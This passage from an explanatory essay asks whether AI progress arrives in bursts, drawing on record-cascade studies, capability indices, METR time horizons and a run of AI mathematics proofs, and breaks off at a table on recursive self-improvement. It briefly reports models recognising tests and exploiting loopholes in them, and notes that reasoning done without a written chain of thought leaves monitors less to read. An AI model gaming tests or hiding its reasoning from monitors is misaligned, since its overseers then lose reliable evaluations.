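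These two sequences are famous for their speed, so they show that cascades happen but not how often. They also suggest why the gaps differ so much. Once chemists knew where to look, they could mix and test a new ceramic in days, and dozens of laboratories could try at the same time. The builders of the bomb had to wait for factories to produce enough uranium and plutonium. A cascade leaves the least time for a response when many people can afford to make the next attempt as soon as they hear about the last one.

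## Whether records in machine learning come in bursts

Machine learning meets the conditions for a fast cascade better than most fields. Researchers can often test an idea within days, many groups can afford to try, and public leaderboards show everyone the score to beat. The leaderboards also put the attempts in order, so researchers can check whether one record tends to follow soon after another.

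### Records in nine fields

In the largest such test, *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yian Yin and Dashun Wang analysed 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. Their AI data cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. The other eight datasets cover superconductors, protein structures, biomedical challenges, two series of data science competitions, programming contests, Formula 1 speeds and a laboratory experiment in which volunteers took turns to improve a wheel.

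In all nine fields, gaps between records became roughly four to eight times rarer with each doubling in length. Long gaps become rare much faster in a Poisson process, where only about one gap in 22,000 lasts ten times the average. Most attempts therefore fell in a few long gaps.

Records became rarer as attempts accumulated, but not as rare as chance alone would make them. By chance, going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 would add only 0.7 of a record on average, whereas the number of records would double if every attempt were equally likely to beat the current best.

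A new record was also more likely soon after the last one. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait tended to be. As a result, record counts diverged between tasks in the same field, with some tasks having many records and others hardly any. The variance in the number of records grew roughly with the square of the mean, which is strong overdispersion.

Differences between tasks could explain part of this. Suppose half the tasks are easy and yield a record every 10 attempts, while the other half are hard and yield one every 100. Even if records arrive independently within each task, a recent record suggests that the task is easy, so another record is probably close. The pattern alone doesn't show that one record helps cause the next.

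The programming contests provide better evidence. The earlier contests showed every entry to all contestants immediately, while later ones hid entries for the first two days. Yin and Wang found that open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. In the later contests, records also came faster once entries became visible, although records usually become rarer as a contest goes on. Contestants who could see the best entry could improve on it, so in these contests one record led to another.

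In data science competitions with private entries, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate. Everyone else's rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so after 1,000 attempts it was about a tenth of what it had been after 100. Record holders are probably better competitors in the first place, which would explain some of the difference. Yin and Wang suggest that AI companies that keep their best models private have a similar advantage.

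The evidence about AI itself is limited. Of the 6.8 million solutions, only 0.15% came from AI, while 85% came from Kaggle, a data science platform. The average AI task had just 27 algorithms. Leaderboards also leave out most failed experiments, so the true number of attempts between two AI records is higher than the data show.

### Rare resets and steady refinements

Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a simple model in which every solution has many components, each with its own score. An innovator can either replace all the components with new random ones (a *reset*) or keep the best solution so far and try a new version of one component (a *refinement*). After a successful refinement, the innovator moves to the next component.

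A component that has had little attention is easy to improve. The first new version has an even chance of beating the old one, but after ten tries the chance falls to about one in eleven. Every success moves the search to a fresh component, where another success is likely, so records come in quick succession. The burst ends when the innovator gets stuck on a component that is already very good.

The model gives an approximate formula for the wait until the next record:

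P(W ≥ w) ≈ 1/(w/n + 1) × 1/(w/Q + 1)

Here n is the number of attempts so far, Q is the number since the last record, and the result is the chance that the next record is at least w attempts away. The first factor covers resets and equals n/(n + w), the chance of no new record when only luck matters. The second factor covers refinements and has the same form, but it counts only the attempts since the last record, so the count starts again after each record. The proportion of attempts that are resets cancels out, as long as there are some resets and some refinements.

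Suppose there have been 1,000 attempts and the last record came 10 attempts ago. The chance of no record in the next 10 attempts is 1/1.01 × 1/2, or about 50%, so the chance of a record is also about 50%. If the last record came 200 attempts ago, the chance of no record is 1/1.01 × 1/1.05, or 94%, and the chance of a record is only 6%. The table extends the example.

| Attempts since the last record | Record within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts | Within 200 attempts |
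|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 50 | 17% | 52% | 83% |
| 200 | 6% | 24% | 58% |
| Any number, if only luck matters | 1% | 5% | 17% |

The bursts in this model consist almost entirely of refinements. Resets that set a record become steadily rarer and have no tendency to cluster. A breakthrough that requires new safety measures is usually more like a reset, so the model is much stronger evidence for clusters of small improvements than for clusters of breakthroughs. Small improvements can still add up to something dangerous, for instance if a burst of them makes an AI agent reliable enough to carry out an attack by itself.

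Yin and Wang call these bursts cascades, but in the model one success doesn't make the next component easier to improve. The innovator just hadn't tried that component yet. A reset that puts many improvable components within reach could equally count as a shared cause. The model's fit to the data therefore doesn't settle whether cascades or shared causes explain the bursts.

### From attempts to months

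The formula is based on the number of attempts, so the chance of another record before a safety measure is ready depends on how quickly attempts are made. Suppose a field has had 1,000 attempts, 50 of them since the last record, and a safety measure takes three months. The chance of another record in that time is 39% at 10 attempts a month and 89% at 100 attempts a month. The problem is no easier at the higher rate, but more people or AI agents are working on it.

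These are the chances of any new top score, however small the gain. An algorithm that raises accuracy from 91.2% to 91.3% sets a record, but almost no gain that small needs a response. Estimating the risk of another breakthrough requires knowing how large the improvements are as well as how often they come.

### The size of the jumps before 2022

An earlier study, *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023), examined this question using 1,552 improvements on 435 AI benchmarks up to November 2021. Its data came from Papers with Code, the website that also supplied Yin and Wang's AI data, so the two studies are not independent checks on each other.

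Even the busiest benchmark had only 13 improvements, so Erdil and Sevilla first developed their method on speedruns, in which players try to finish a computer game as quickly as possible. These gave them 1,731 records in 25 categories. In both settings, the improvements shrank as records accumulated. On AI benchmarks they shrank roughly with the square root of the number of records, so the sixteenth improvement was typically about a quarter the size of the first. (The sizes are in log-odds, a scale on which going from 90% to 99% correct is a bigger step than going from 50% to 59%.)

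Individual improvements varied widely around this trend. At any given point, 95% of them fell within a range whose upper end was about 54 times its lower end. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that at most about one improvement in fifty is ten times the recent size, which would mean no more than about 31 of the 1,552. Someone following hundreds of benchmarks should expect to see such a jump now and then, though it would surprise someone following only one.

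They also rejected the idea that AI progress is a random search at a constant pace. In such a search, each gap between records should typically be 2.7 times as long as the one before. If the first gap lasted a month, the tenth would last about 675 years. The actual gaps stayed about the same or grew slowly.

Random search might still explain the records if the number of attempts was growing exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla object that this explanation can fit almost any history of records if one can choose both the rate of attempts and how much results vary by luck. Yin and Wang counted the attempts directly and still found more records than luck would produce.

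The speedruns also provide a little evidence about whether larger changes cluster. In a few of the 25 categories, slow progress suddenly sped up, but this didn't seem to happen more than once in any category. Erdil and Sevilla acknowledge that these are too few cases for a proper test.

Recent official assessments leave more room for sudden change. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI systems speed up AI research. They also warn that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. An ability that grew gradually could therefore seem to appear suddenly because the tests had missed it.

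### A small step and a steeper line

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI capability, Epoch AI fits one straight line to the scores of record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it. The second line starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the first, which equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. By June 2026, the second line's steeper slope had added nearly 14 points more than the earlier rate would have, about three times the initial 4.7-point jump.

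Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this acceleration was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. The best fit overall was again a pair of lines with a jump between them, the second two to three times as steep as the first.

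Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the data can't rule out a gradual change. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens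 whatever led to the successful ones. Progress on tasks without a clear right answer may not have accelerated as much.

METR's time horizon also looks more like a line that has steepened than a series of steps. The long-run doubling time of about seven months hardly changed when METR revised its set of tasks, but recent progress has been faster. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of about tenfold a year since 2024, or a doubling about every three and a half months. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

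The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. METR measures the length of a task by how long people took when they succeeded, which ignores failed attempts and differences between people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the difference between people could make each model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. With that much uncertainty, a change of slope can be detected over a year or two, but a jump from one model to the next would have to be very large to stand out.

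There may have been another acceleration in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, according to Epoch AI. Extending the trend for reasoning models to that month gives 168, with a 90% range whose upper end is about 174, so the new score was roughly five months ahead of the trend. This could be a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. A faster trend would fit METR's finding, discussed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025.

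Thirteen reasoning models set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, at intervals of 53 days on average. If the records had been independent events occurring at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the standard deviation of the intervals would also have been about 53 days. It was 26 days, so the records were spaced more evenly than independent events would be and did not come in bursts.

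Companies probably cause much of this regularity by releasing new models every few months, regardless of when the underlying advances happened. Several of the records were also set by margins too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but its score was uncertain by about two points either way.

### The first reasoning models

The change of slope in 2024 began with a single group of models. The table lists every model released by the end of February 2025 that Epoch AI classifies as a reasoning model, followed by the next two models to set a record. The release dates and scores come from Epoch AI.

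| Model | Developer | Release | Days since the previous release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | – | 135.8 and 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 34 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google DeepMind | 21 January 2025 | 1 | 136.2 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 31 January 2025 | 10 | 141.5 |
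| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 35 | 144.6 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 | 147.1 |

Four companies each released a reasoning model within five weeks in early 2025. This looks partly like a cascade. OpenAI had shown that models could learn to reason at length and that this made them much better, so other laboratories knew what to try, as chemists did after the first ceramic superconductor was discovered.

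DeepSeek and Google released their models one day apart, so neither release can have prompted the other. Both companies already had strong language models and enough computing power to train them further. Epoch AI points out that three related changes arrived within the same few months: more reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. The burst therefore came partly from shared causes, and the dates can't show how much each cause contributed.

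DeepSeek-R1 shows a weakness of counting records. It scored three points less than o1, so it doesn't appear in a list of records. But DeepSeek let anyone download the model and described how it was trained, while OpenAI had kept o1's training method largely secret. R1 may therefore have done more than o1 to make later models easier to build. Safety measures that depend on a company controlling access to its model also had little more than four months after o1-preview before people could run a comparable model on their own computers.

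The record rose by 13.4 points in the 329 days from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which is close to 15 points a year in both periods. Gains should have slowed if the burst had run out, as the decline in new ideas that Lu and colleagues measured might suggest, and sped up if a cascade had been growing. The steady rate doesn't prove that the method itself stayed as effective, since developers used more computing power every year and that could have hidden a decline.

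### What an average conceals

An average can rise smoothly even if the score on every task jumps. If AI systems go from 0% to 100% on another ten of a hundred tasks each month, the average score rises by ten points a month for ten months. Bursts on individual tasks, like those in Yin and Wang's data, are therefore compatible with a nearly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Whether bursts on different tasks coincide matters a great deal for safety work. Yin and Wang measured the waits on each task separately, so their results don't show whether bursts on many tasks tend to come in the same month. The change of slope in 2024 shows that a shared cause can speed up progress on many tasks at about the same time, at least in mathematics and programming.

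The time horizon also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts only on the remaining third. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 had an even chance on every task of that length.

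One ability can also jump while the average moves much less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task OpenAI's model can handle without writing out a chain of thought. Safety researchers care about this because monitors have less to read when a model can do more without written reasoning. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 had the horizon passing 7 minutes by 2028 and reaching 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute found 30 minutes on mathematics.

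Astra's horizon of 30 minutes was three or four years ahead of the forecast. That is a sizeable discontinuity. In the same autumn, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was only about five months ahead of its trend. The exact size of Astra's lead is uncertain because the model came close to the maximum score on the tests. Its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, though even 8 minutes would have been well ahead of the forecast.

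An average can also hide a weakness. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If this kind of judgement is now the weakest component in research, a sudden improvement in it could have a large effect that the smooth trend in programming did not indicate.

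### Pass-or-fail scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady gains look sudden on long tasks, just as it can on short answers. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks, typically gives each model eight attempts at each, and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR recovers a smooth measure by comparing tasks of many different lengths, but steady gains can still look sudden to someone who watches a single task.

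Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. With a time horizon of one hour, it gets through one hour of work half the time, two hours a quarter of the time, and so on. The table shows its chances of completing a task that takes an expert eight hours.

| Time horizon | Chance of passing on one attempt | Chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
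| 30 minutes | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 32% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 99.8% |
| 4 hours | 25% | Almost 100% |
| 8 hours | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 16 hours | 71% | Almost 100% |

Each row is one doubling of the horizon, so the agent improves at a constant rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, the chance of passing on one attempt rises from 6% to 71% in a year. With a hundred attempts, at least one success goes from almost impossible to almost certain in eight months. This faster rise matters when one success is enough and people can recognise it, as with a working cyberattack or a proof that a computer can check.

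The third column assumes that the attempts are independent, which is too optimistic. GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and another hundred attempts at those would probably have failed too. For some problems, the number of attempts hardly matters until a better model arrives, when several of these problems may become solvable together.

The time-horizon scale can also make steady progress look like a burst. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system that improves steadily will therefore pass through this range quickly, and its horizon will seem to leap. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

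Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. Extra length adds little difficulty in this range, so the rise probably required less improvement than another threefold rise would.

Testers can get earlier warning by looking for rare successes, but this takes many attempts. In the table, an agent with a one-hour horizon passes the eight-hour task about once in 250 attempts. A tester who makes eight attempts will see no successes 97% of the time, while someone who runs a hundred copies of the same agent has about a one-in-three chance of at least one success.

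## What the run of AI results in mathematics in 2026 shows

The densest run of AI breakthroughs so far has been in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help researchers who were stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In February 2026, mathematicians gave entrants a week to try their AI models on ten research-level questions. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By May, models were answering questions that experts had failed to resolve for decades.

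| Published in 2026 | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | – | Large sets of points in a plane can have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 (the unit distance conjecture). |
| July | About 2 months | In three or more dimensions, a polynomial formula can be reversible near every point without being reversible overall, so the Jacobian conjecture is false. |
| 8 September | 6 to 10 weeks | The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. |
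| 6 October | 28 days | An OpenAI model solves, or makes substantial progress on, 372 open problems. |
| 26 October | 20 days | A computer can solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, in less than exponential time, so the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. |
| 20 November | 25 days | The Riemann hypothesis is true, so the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a simple prediction. |
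| 23 November | 3 days | Calculating the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications (VP ≠ VNP). |
| 24 November | 1 day | The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4, and no method can do better. |
| 4 December | 10 days | A four-dimensional space can have the overall shape of a sphere but a different smooth structure, so the smooth Poincaré conjecture is false. |

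Most of the later results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Jacobian counterexample hardly needed one because, as Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), it is extremely quick to verify. He added that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

The dates alone are weak evidence of clustering. The six gaps since 8 September average 14.5 days, with a standard deviation of about 11 days. If results arrived independently and at a constant average rate, the two figures would be about equal. Three results came within five days in November, but seven dates picked at random between 8 September and 4 December would include three or more within five days of one another about one time in five. The increase in the average rate is clearer, because the earlier gaps lasted weeks or months.

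The rate also depends on what counts as one breakthrough. The table leaves out OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on 1 August, which would split one of the longest gaps. It also treats the release of 6 October as a single entry. If each of the 372 problems counted separately, that day would have more breakthroughs than the rest of the year combined. The overdispersion would then be enormous, but it would reflect OpenAI's choice of release date.

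### When the models found the proofs

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) links to fourteen papers from the October release, each with a date in its file name. Eleven of the dates fall between 23 and 25 September, one is 2 October and two are 5 October. Most of these proofs therefore existed at least eleven days before anyone outside OpenAI could read them. The dates are not exact discovery dates, since OpenAI seems to have changed them when it revised a paper. One paper in the collection is dated 7 October, the day after the release.

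The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a clearer comparison. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. The hypothesis was that each additional variable multiplies the worst-case solving time by roughly a fixed factor. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October that their models had refuted it. But Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says its model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. OpenAI's announcement can't have prompted a discovery made ten days earlier, though it may have prompted Anthropic to publish.

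It happened again four weeks later, when Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November and OpenAI released its own later the same day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The techniques look similar, but Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound. OpenAI's model probably found its proof independently, since a model that had read Anthropic's paper would hardly have stopped at a weaker bound.

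The dates probably matched because the companies publish finished work when a rival does, or agree on a date. Independent discovery does not explain the matches. If each company had published on a random day of the same month, the chance of a match would be about one in 30, and the chance of two matches in two months would be about one in 900.

A human proof came out early for the same reason. On 20 November, hours after the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the president of the American Mathematical Society posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that another mathematician had been checking it for months, and that the plan had been to spend a year polishing the writing. Many number theorists are withholding judgement, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. Even if this proof is right,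 its release date shows only that one publication prompted another.

Companies also hold results back. The start-up Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing posed by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The company told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before announcing it in early November, as he recounts in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). OpenAI had already timed its proof of another old problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, to the public release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

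The one-day and three-day gaps in November are therefore poor evidence of how quickly one discovery followed another. They still matter to people outside the companies, who can't respond to a result until they hear about it.

### Results that used earlier results

Some results in the October release built on others. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a procedure that determines whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for whole-number solutions, and OpenAI's model proved the same for fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

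A second case concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the points in a certain vertical strip where the Riemann zeta function equals zero lie on the strip's centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out such zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Leech and colleagues found four other papers in the release that cite this result, and a follow-up appeared later in October.

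In total, at least five papers built on, or at least cited, other new results. If each counts as a follow-on, the branching number within the release is about 0.01. The true figure is surely higher, because Leech and colleagues described only some of the 722 papers in detail. But for a branching number of 0.8, about 300 of the 372 results would have to be follow-ons. Tracing the citations would help show how many are, though a citation doesn't always mean that a proof needed the earlier result.

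The way OpenAI produced the results is also evidence against a large cascade. Almost all came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Such an agent could use another new result only if someone gave it access to that result.

Links between releases are stronger. The October papers included a method for multiplying matrices in time n^(9/4), and seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. The method gave the model an exact number to aim for, although it didn't prove the limit. Similarly, OpenAI's October paper on the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, barely improved on a record from the 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that in November the company found the true rate at which the number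 of steps grows, again with a matching limit.

After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, researchers posted simpler refutations within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This shows how quickly people can build on an AI result they understand. The simpler proofs establish the same thing, so they are not further breakthroughs. New algorithms would be better evidence of a cascade. Researchers now have reason to look for faster algorithms where they had given up, because many arguments that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis.

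The most important candidate for a cascade came in December. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, announced solutions to many major problems in number theory. In a message quoted in *The Singularity* (Woit, 2026), he said the key was to find "the right definition, at which point everything was ready". This is very close to what Yudkowsky meant by an insight. Woit could not find the definition in any form he could read, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the solutions depended on it.

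People did some of the earlier work behind these results. OpenAI gave two proofs that the smooth Poincaré conjecture is false. One uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison and two colleagues had developed. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, adds that only the other proof, which takes a different route, had been checked in Lean. Human ideas may also have contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) and *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) cover the dispute.

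If Buckmaster is right, a rumour about a promising method was enough to start a successful search. Such links are hard to detect because papers rarely cite rumours.

### One model and about 4,000 problems

A shared cause explains the October release much better than a cascade does. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to one unreleased model, which solved or partly solved 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, and very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. The problems came from most areas of mathematics, and few of the answers would have helped solve the others.

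The number of breakthroughs that day depended partly on the choice of how many problems to try. At the same success rate, 400 problems would have produced about 37 results and 40,000 would have produced about 3,700, assuming that anyone could find so many suitable problems. Because the agents can work in parallel, the gaps between such results reflect how many attempts a company paid for, and it can make them as short as it likes.

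The zero-free strip is an exception. OpenAI has acknowledged that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes result also took a large effort, with OpenAI running 10,000 agents on an unreleased model for 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours. The hardest problems may therefore stay unsolved until a company has a better model and commits a lot of computing power to them.

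The same-day proofs also point to a shared cause. Two companies with strong models, trained on much of the same mathematical literature, each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved that VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI would apparently have had both results without Anthropic. Strong models have also produced major results for other groups. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for a classic problem about networks, and wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas.

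The gaps between results shrank during the run, and four of the table's nine entries fall in its last fifteen days. If a single model had caused the whole run, the gaps should have grown as the easier problems ran out. Reactive publishing may explain part of the change, but so may better models or larger efforts. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture suggests that different systems can solve different problems. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried to prove the conjecture and was surprised that the company's October release did not include it. Another group proved it with a Claude model soon afterwards.

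The three explanations apply to different parts of the record. Release timing explains most of the very short gaps in November, and one model produced most of the October results. Cascades explain a few links within the October release and probably several between October and December. Those later links deserve the most attention because they connect some of the largest results.

### What people had expected

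In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that there would be plenty of warning before AI became dangerous, and that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these famous problems.) He wrote this in September, a week after the Navier–Stokes result.

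Few people seem to have expected the next result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so soon. In August, Scientific American described the hypothesis as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on it. Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. One of his readers, however, had bet that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. These anecdotes can't show how well forecasters did as a group.

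The Riemann hypothesis nevertheless gives some support to the gradual view, because weaker results came before the proof. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic staff member who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros on the centre line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described this on 10 August. OpenAI's zero-free strip followed in October and the full proof in November.

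Experts had not expected even this much warning. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined anyone could prove such a strong intermediate result without also proving the hypothesis. Instead, the proof came in at least two steps. But only about six weeks separated the strip from the full proof, and people who took the strip as a warning could not have known how soon the rest would come.

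Aaronson's reactions grew stronger as the run continued. In October he wrote that any one of the results he had listed could easily have been "result of the year" in some area. By 25 November he felt that the previous week was "very much like I would've always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity", and he hoped that it would affect only hard mathematical problems. His confidence that P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science, changed less. It had dropped from 97% to 95% after the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. But he now expected a proof of P ≠ NP sooner, and felt that it was "not far".

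Other mathematicians doubt that such proofs advance understanding. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about asking why something is true, which 17 million lines of Lean code do not answer. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz needed help from AI to read OpenAI's proof of a conjecture she had long worked on. This affects how fast a cascade can go, because people may need years to absorb an idea from such a proof, while another AI system could use it the same day.

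### How many advances in AI lie behind the results

The results show that AI systems can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, in many areas of mathematics and often from a single prompt. Checking proofs in Lean makes this unusually certain. As of 20 November, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed a retraction, though several without certificates had. Of the 372 October results, 42% came with a complete certificate. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others within days of the release.

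The run is much weaker evidence about the time between advances in AI itself. The results came from a handful of models, most of them unreleased when they found the proofs. One such model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May while OpenAI was evaluating it. An early version of Astra produced the ten results of August for less than $2,000 each, according to Willison (2026). The companies have not said how much each model improved on the one before. If reasoning models kept setting records on the Epoch Capabilities Index every 53 days, they set about four between May and early December. Several hundred theorems could therefore have come from about four improvements in AI, and perhaps from fewer.

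Anthropic's two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis show why these improvements can't be dated from results. Claude had failed by August and succeeded by November, so something changed in at most a few months. The model may have improved, but a non-mathematician prompted the first attempt, while Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided the second. Nobody can tell how much of the difference came from Claude without repeating the first attempt on the newer model.

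Fast progress in mathematics does not imply equally fast progress elsewhere. A computer can check a proof, and an attempt may cost only a few hundred dollars, so a company can afford thousands of failures. Few of the results are likely to make AI systems better. Results on matrix multiplication seem the most likely to help, since training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices. However, the methods with the lowest exponents have usually been slower in practice than simpler ones, except on matrices far larger than any that computers handle.

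A better test would use a fixed set of problems. OpenAI's model left about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems unsolved, and the company could give those to each new model with the same computing power and prompts. If the share solved rose by a few percentage points each time, that would suggest steady progress, even if announcements still came in bursts. A jump from almost nothing to a third between one model and the next would be a discontinuity in the models themselves.

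## Whether AI that does AI research shortens the gaps

Research on AI can improve the models that do it, whereas a proof in number theory does little to improve the model that found it. A better training method leads to a better model, which can then do more of the next round of research. The end point would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI had not reached that point by June 2026, but Claude was already speeding up the company's research.

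This feedback puts more and better AI researchers to work on later discoveries, so an improvement can bring forward breakthroughs unrelated to it. The later discoveries stay as hard as before or get harder, unlike in a cascade such as the one that followed the first ceramic superconductor, where the first discovery made later ones easier.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The usual model of this feedback depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do, and cumulative research is all the research on AI software so far.

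*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the moment when AI has taken over AI research. Computing power stays constant, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems work twice as fast. So each doubling takes

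2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
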